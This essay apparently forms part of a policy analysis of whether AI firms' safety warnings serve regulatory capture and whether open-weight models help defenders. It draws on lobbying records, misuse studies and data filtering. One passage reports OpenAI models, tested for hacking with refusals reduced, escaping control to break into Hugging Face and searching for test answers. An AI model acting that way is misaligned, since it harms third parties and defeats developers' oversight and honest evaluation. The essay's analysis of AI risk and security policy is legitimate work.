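"Regulatory capture" has two nearly opposite meanings in this debate. Ng means rules so demanding that newcomers can't meet them. *Regulatory Capture*, which quotes him approvingly, defines it as "letting corporations write lax rules that lead to public harm". If Ng is right, the leading closed developers should push for licences, audits and reporting duties, support bills that contain them, and resist exemptions for small or open developers. A company seeking lax rules would praise regulation in general and fight any bill with real penalties. A company that sincerely feared its own technology should sometimes support rules that cost it money. A company can have more than one of these motives, so the lobbying record can only make some of them more or less likely.

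OpenAI's conduct in 2023 fits Ng's account. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that May that regulation was "essential" and proposed licensing the most capable models. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding rules. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, points out that this lobbying came only fifteen months after Altman's testimony. Google and Meta also fought the bill. Anthropic first opposed it and then gave it lukewarm support, writing that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this".

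SB 1047 would have burdened open developers more than closed ones, so anyone who wanted to hold back open models had reason to support it. Two of the biggest closed developers tried to stop it. They may have wanted federal rules they could shape themselves, but companies that simply dislike being regulated would also oppose a costly state law. The state laws that did pass are also consistent with a simple dislike of regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills made little progress, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

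Anthropic's record is more mixed. It endorsed SB 53, the milder California law that followed. The law requires large developers to be open about their safety practices. Anthropic argued that without it, laboratories might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete, and that SB 53 would create a "level playing field". A company that already pays for safety work would want its competitors to pay for it too, whether it cares about safety or market share.

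According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models in July 2026, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who said the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. The companies disagreed about how much regulation they wanted for themselves. Anthropic had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision.

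Days later OpenAI and Google signed the industry letter defending open weights. This seems to contradict Ng's charge, since he would expect closed developers not to sign. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, argues that OpenAI would lose very little by signing in public while lobbying against Chinese open models in private. The signature is therefore weak evidence about whether Ng's charge applies to OpenAI.

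### Which executives warn about extinction

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what technology leaders had said about the risk of extinction from AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all warned that AI could cause human extinction, as had Musk. The heads of the larger companies mostly played the danger down or avoided the question, though one would expect most of them to encourage fear of extinction if it were good for their companies. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven.

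Lovely also found that Altman's warnings had become milder as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023 he no longer expected everyone to go extinct. If he had invented the fear to protect a product, we would expect his warnings to have begun once he had one.

This disproves the broad version of the charge, a conspiracy of "Big Tech". Ng's claim about *some* companies could still hold, because Nvidia and Meta had good commercial reasons to play down the danger. But Microsoft and Amazon had invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic and would have gained from rules that protected those companies, and their chief executives did not join in the warnings. Lovely's survey is two years old, and a count made today might look different, since Fortune (2026) described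 many technology leaders as sounding the alarm by this August.

### Amodei's reply and Anthropic's draft bill

Dario Amodei answered the charge in a post for Anthropic on 27 July 2026, three days after the date of the industry letter. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He said a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He was more worried that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression, which it could do whether or not anyone published the weights.

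He also said the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, with less capable ones exempt. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but doubted its claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

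The first two measures would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which also make the strongest open models, so Amodei's stated aims coincide with his company's interests. Testing is different, because Anthropic would have to pass the tests too. Foundation Capital says the three demands together "amount to something close" to a ban. That seems too strong for the testing rule, which would stop only models that fail or whose developers refuse to take part. Much would depend on who sets the tests and how long they take. Sacks predicted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, with models waiting in long queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. But testing a frontier model is not a well-understood routine like inspecting a kitchen.

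Kahn also reports Amodei's claim in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* gives the best reply, which is that an exemption protects a start-up only until it becomes a serious competitor, and that a $1 billion spending threshold could apply to a well-funded laboratory before it has earned anything. Anthropic already employs the lawyers, evaluators and safety staff that its framework would require, so a legal duty would add little to its costs but a lot to those of its challengers.

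In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override some state laws. Outside evaluators would check the models, but they would need no licence and the laboratories could pay them.

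A company trying to shut out open competitors would be unlikely to write this bill. Stanciuc and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, report no duty specific to open weights. The court procedure would make it harder to block any model, open or closed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, complained that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That is a serious weakness in a safety law, but it would also keep newcomers' costs down.

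Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns. So he agrees with Ng about the motive, but accuses the company of wanting rules that are too weak. He suggests that Anthropic, after its trouble with the administration, was trying to protect itself from the government. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wants in law, and that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that by circulating a bill, a company shows what it is asking for.

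The record supports the claim that AI companies lobby for their own interests much better than it supports Ng's claim that they do so by trying to impose strict rules on others. The draft bill and the fight over SB 1047 both look more like attempts to avoid such rules. Ng's account fits best where a measure would mainly burden Anthropic's competitors, as with distillation and the terms of Fable 5.

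### Commercial interests on the open side

The same test should apply to those who defend open weights. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run their own models, so it gains when more companies can run them, and the export controls Amodei supports would cost it sales. Hugging Face's business depends on developers sharing models. Meta, which sold advertising, gave Llama away, and that put pressure on companies that charged for their models. a16z is one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, and its *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* notes that billions of dollars are going into businesses built on open approaches. Ng himself runs an investment firm, AI Fund, and several AI ventures, and companies like these benefit from cheap models and light regulation.

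If public positions that match commercial interests are evidence of bad faith, Nvidia looks at least as suspect as Anthropic, because Huang's dismissal of AI's dangers and Nvidia's support for open weights both suit the company's business. Foundation Capital, a venture investor, writes that "Everyone in this fight is self-interested" and advises asking whose interests match your own. That advice is sensible for a start-up choosing a supplier, but it is less useful for a government deciding whether to allow a model's release, because the people a misused model might harm include many who never bought anything from either side.

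### Whether the risk is real

A danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit. Insurance companies gain when people fear fires, but fires do destroy houses. Proving that Altman and Amodei were insincere would not weaken the safety case against open weights. To answer that case, Ng needs to show that the risk is small.

In his Senate statement, Ng tried to estimate the chance that a rogue AI would cause human extinction within a century. He gave a leading AI system less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting a goal that involved wiping out humanity. He put the chance that other AI systems would fail to notice and stop it, and the chance that it would gain the means to kill everyone, at less than 1 in 100 each. Multiplying the three gives a chance of less than 1 in 10 million. Ng called the exercise hypothetical and admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable.

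Listing the steps explicitly helps readers see where they disagree. But Ng offers little evidence for his figures, and someone who gave each step a 1 in 10 chance would get 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times higher than his result. The steps are also related, because a system capable enough to obtain the means of killing everyone would probably be better at hiding from other systems too. The later steps should therefore be more likely once the earlier ones have happened.

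A more basic problem for the dispute over open weights is that the estimate covers only a rogue AI, while most of the harms that critics wanted developers to test for involve people misusing a model. Ng discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same statement but did not estimate the risk of either, and asked the government to fund people who could. By June 2026 he had accepted that there was a legitimate risk of cyberattacks, after Mythos had shown what a model could do. Mythos came from Anthropic, a company he accuses of using safety arguments against its competitors.

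## Clem Delangue's case that open models help defenders, and how it has been tested

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes a more practical argument than Ng's: open models make people safer because outsiders can study them and defenders can run them without asking permission. In July 2026 his company had to use open models in its own defence when an AI agent broke into its systems.

### What Delangue told Congress in 2023

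Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, told the House Science Committee that openness enables safety research. His example was watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's writing so that a program can later detect it. Researchers at the University of Maryland worked with OPT, a language model that Meta had released. Their method makes the model more likely to choose certain words at each step. They could hardly have tried this on a model they could reach only through a chat window.

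Watermarking is an example of a safeguard that open models helped researchers develop, because the research needs access to the model itself. But watermarks are much easier to enforce on closed models, since anyone who runs a downloaded model controls how it picks its words and can switch the watermark off.

Delangue also argued that open developers can comply better with regulation, citing a Stanford study that scored developers against the draft of the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha scored below 25 per cent, while Hugging Face's own BigScience project was the only one he placed above 75 per cent. EleutherAI, another open developer, scored highest on disclosure. But much of what the draft required was documentation, which favours a project that publishes nearly everything. Most developers of open-weight models publish far less than BigScience did, and a well-documented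 model can still be dangerous.

Delangue conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors". To address this, Hugging Face documented models, restricted access to sensitive ones, moderated its site and promoted licences that forbid harmful uses. These measures probably deter careless users but not determined attackers, and the site also hosts the thousands of "uncensored" models that Petropoulos and colleagues describe.

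### The charge of marketing

By 2026 Delangue was also questioning the critics' motives. In a television interview that June, while officials were scrutinising Anthropic's Mythos, he said being labelled "too dangerous" might be good marketing for an AI company. This is a milder charge than Ng's, since a warning can be both sincere and good publicity.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, addressed the same suspicion at the UN Security Council in September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, he acknowledged that many people think the warnings are a stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the evidence of AI agents misbehaving. If Anthropic's warnings were marketing, they backfired in June, when they helped prompt American restrictions on the company's own models,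 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026 an autonomous AI agent got into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, and staff shut it out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a report in Ng's newsletter The Batch. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that the agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company said it had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site and did not yet know who was responsible.

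Staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agent had done. They first sent it to leading closed models through commercial APIs. According to The Batch, the models were Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

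Staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company's systems.

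On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with their refusals deliberately reduced, and the models had searched for the answers to the test.

Some later accounts overstated the open model's role. Perrigo wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model. According to the company, its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company then used GLM-5.2 to analyse the log. The disclosure does not name the models in the monitoring system.

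### What one case can show

The Hugging Face incident proves that guardrails on closed models can obstruct legitimate defenders during a real attack, and that an open model can fill the gap. Before July 2026 a sceptic could have called that problem hypothetical. Like a medical case report, the incident is a single case without a control group, though such reports often prompt larger studies.

Delangue drew a much broader conclusion. "Defenders need the same capabilities," he told Fortune, and open source was the fastest way to give them to everyone, not only the biggest companies (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). To support that, someone would have to count the attacks that open models make possible as well as the ones they help to stop. Public reports are likely to favour the defenders, who have more reason than attackers to disclose that an open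 model worked for them.

After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which lets approved security teams use its models' cyber capabilities. If Hugging Face had arranged such access before July, a closed model might have analysed the log as well as GLM-5.2 did. But Hugging Face would still have depended on an outside provider's approval and had to send that provider stolen credentials. It advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run locally before an incident, so running a model locally also takes preparation.

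Running such a model locally is easier for Hugging Face than for most organisations. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for defenders who lacked a rack of expensive processors. Another replied that four desktop-sized machines could run GLM-5.2 and would not be hugely expensive. That may be true, but a small hospital would also need someone who knew how to set them up.

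David Sacks took the incident as a reason to loosen the guardrails on American models, and wrote that there was no reason to limit those models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face had already written that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it sent its feedback to the providers. Hugging Face's position seems more sensible, because a provider could make its guardrails better at recognising defenders, or approve some customers in advance, without removing the guardrails for everyone.

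The attack complicates the case for both sides because it came from closed models. Their developer, OpenAI, lost track of them for several days, so keeping the weights private did not keep other companies safe. Delangue made this point in a statement published by OpenAI, writing that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". But OpenAI afterwards deactivated the unreleased model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Nobody could have done that with published weights, and the best open models are only a few months behind closed ones.

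Delangue took his argument to the Security Council on 23 September, at the meeting where Bengio spoke. He said that open-source AI had helped his team fight off the attack (Stanciuc, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*, 2026). Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), an enthusiastic account on a French site run by an open-source vendor, lists his main points. He said the greatest danger was a few private companies having sole control of powerful models, and that critical infrastructure should not depend on systems nobody can inspect. He also wanted a binding duty to publish the logs of escaped agents. That duty would be useful whoever is right about open weights, because researchers could study many incidents instead of one.

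Three weeks before the speech, Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Delangue had a commercial interest in open models long before the sale. The log of the attack is still good evidence, but his interest is a reason to be careful with the general claims he bases on the log.

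### Whether defenders keep up

Delangue's argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same skill. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can exploit it or fix it. If both sides have equally good models, a defender with access to the source code and permission to change it has real advantages, but only if users install the fix in time.

A rival plan is to give defenders the best models first. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which it withheld from the public and shared with selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* considers the restrictions excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, suggests that early access for defenders could make the lag of open models, which it put at about six months, an advantage, because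 defenders could prepare before everyone had the same capability. But it adds that deciding who counts as a defender is difficult. Hugging Face's experience shows why that decision matters. The company hosts millions of models and was an obvious target, but the closed models it tried when it was attacked would not help.

Open models may help defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei worried that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He compared this to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. A defender with the same model as the attacker might design a vaccine sooner, but would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to millions of people. The Hugging Face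 incident doesn't test this concern, because the company could close its security holes within days.

Amodei thought attackers were at least as likely to win as to lose, but he did not claim to have proved that they would. He wanted rigorous testing before release to answer the question. Even a very thorough test would leave part of the disagreement open, because it can show what a model is able to do but not how fast hospitals or software users would respond.

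### Estimating marginal risk

The usual method for estimating marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). An analyst first specifies the threat, including who would attack whom and how. The analyst then estimates how large the risk is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. Next, the analyst assesses how much risk an open model adds and how easily the defences could adapt, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

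Suppose criminals with existing tools succeed in 100 attacks a year, and an open model would enable 10 more. If defenders with the same model could stop 15, releasing it would reduce the total to 95. Delangue is in effect claiming that open models prevent more attacks than they enable, and Amodei doubts this, at least for biology. In practice, neither the number of attacks enabled nor the number prevented is known.

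When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier research on misuse, they found that most studies had skipped steps and could not establish the marginal risk. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low at the time for models that find software flaws automatically. They judged it already considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image generators had made such pictures easy to produce and defences were weak. The cybersecurity judgement predates Mythos by two years, so it is weak evidence about current models.

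OpenAI's test of gpt-oss came closer to an experiment. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with web browsing, and separately at hacking puzzles. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

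This test is demanding because the testers acted as attackers and removed the guardrails first. But the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, since the public could use o3 only with its guardrails on. A criminal might prefer the weaker model that never refuses. The comparison with other open models avoids that problem, but its baseline keeps changing, which Petropoulos and colleagues object to. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

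*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The result supports Ng's point that laboratory work is hard to learn from a chatbot. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also did not compare open models with closed ones, or test trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

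Petropoulos and colleagues cite a warning in the International AI Safety Report, a review led from Britain, that future open-weight models are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. Marginal risk therefore has to be re-estimated as models improve, and their hacking ability in particular has grown quickly.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

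If guardrails are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material by filtering its training data. This is more direct than earlier methods, which tried to erase such knowledge from a finished model. Critics objected that those methods either damaged useful abilities or were easy to get around. Open developers have done some of the main work on filtering.

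EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested it in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. Their resistance was more than ten times better than that of existing safeguards added after training. This result is probably the strongest technical reply to the critics' claim that nobody can build lasting safeguards into an open model.

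A filtered model could still use the dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might, so an attacker with the right documents would get around much of the protection. The models were also small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show whether a far larger one could work out the missing facts from the biology it would still need for medical uses.

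Moonshot used filtering in a leading commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product, whereas the knowledge needed for a biological weapon may be easier to separate. The scores don't show whether further training would restore the lost points, or how much harm the model could do outside a test.

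Filtering training data more thoroughly would conflict with Delangue's argument. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it could read an attacker's commands and explain them, and a model trained without such material might do that badly. This matters less in biology, since few defenders need a downloadable model that can explain how to make a weapon. In cybersecurity, the developer of an open model has to decide how much help to deny defenders in order to hinder attackers, and cannot later make an exception for a company like Hugging Face.
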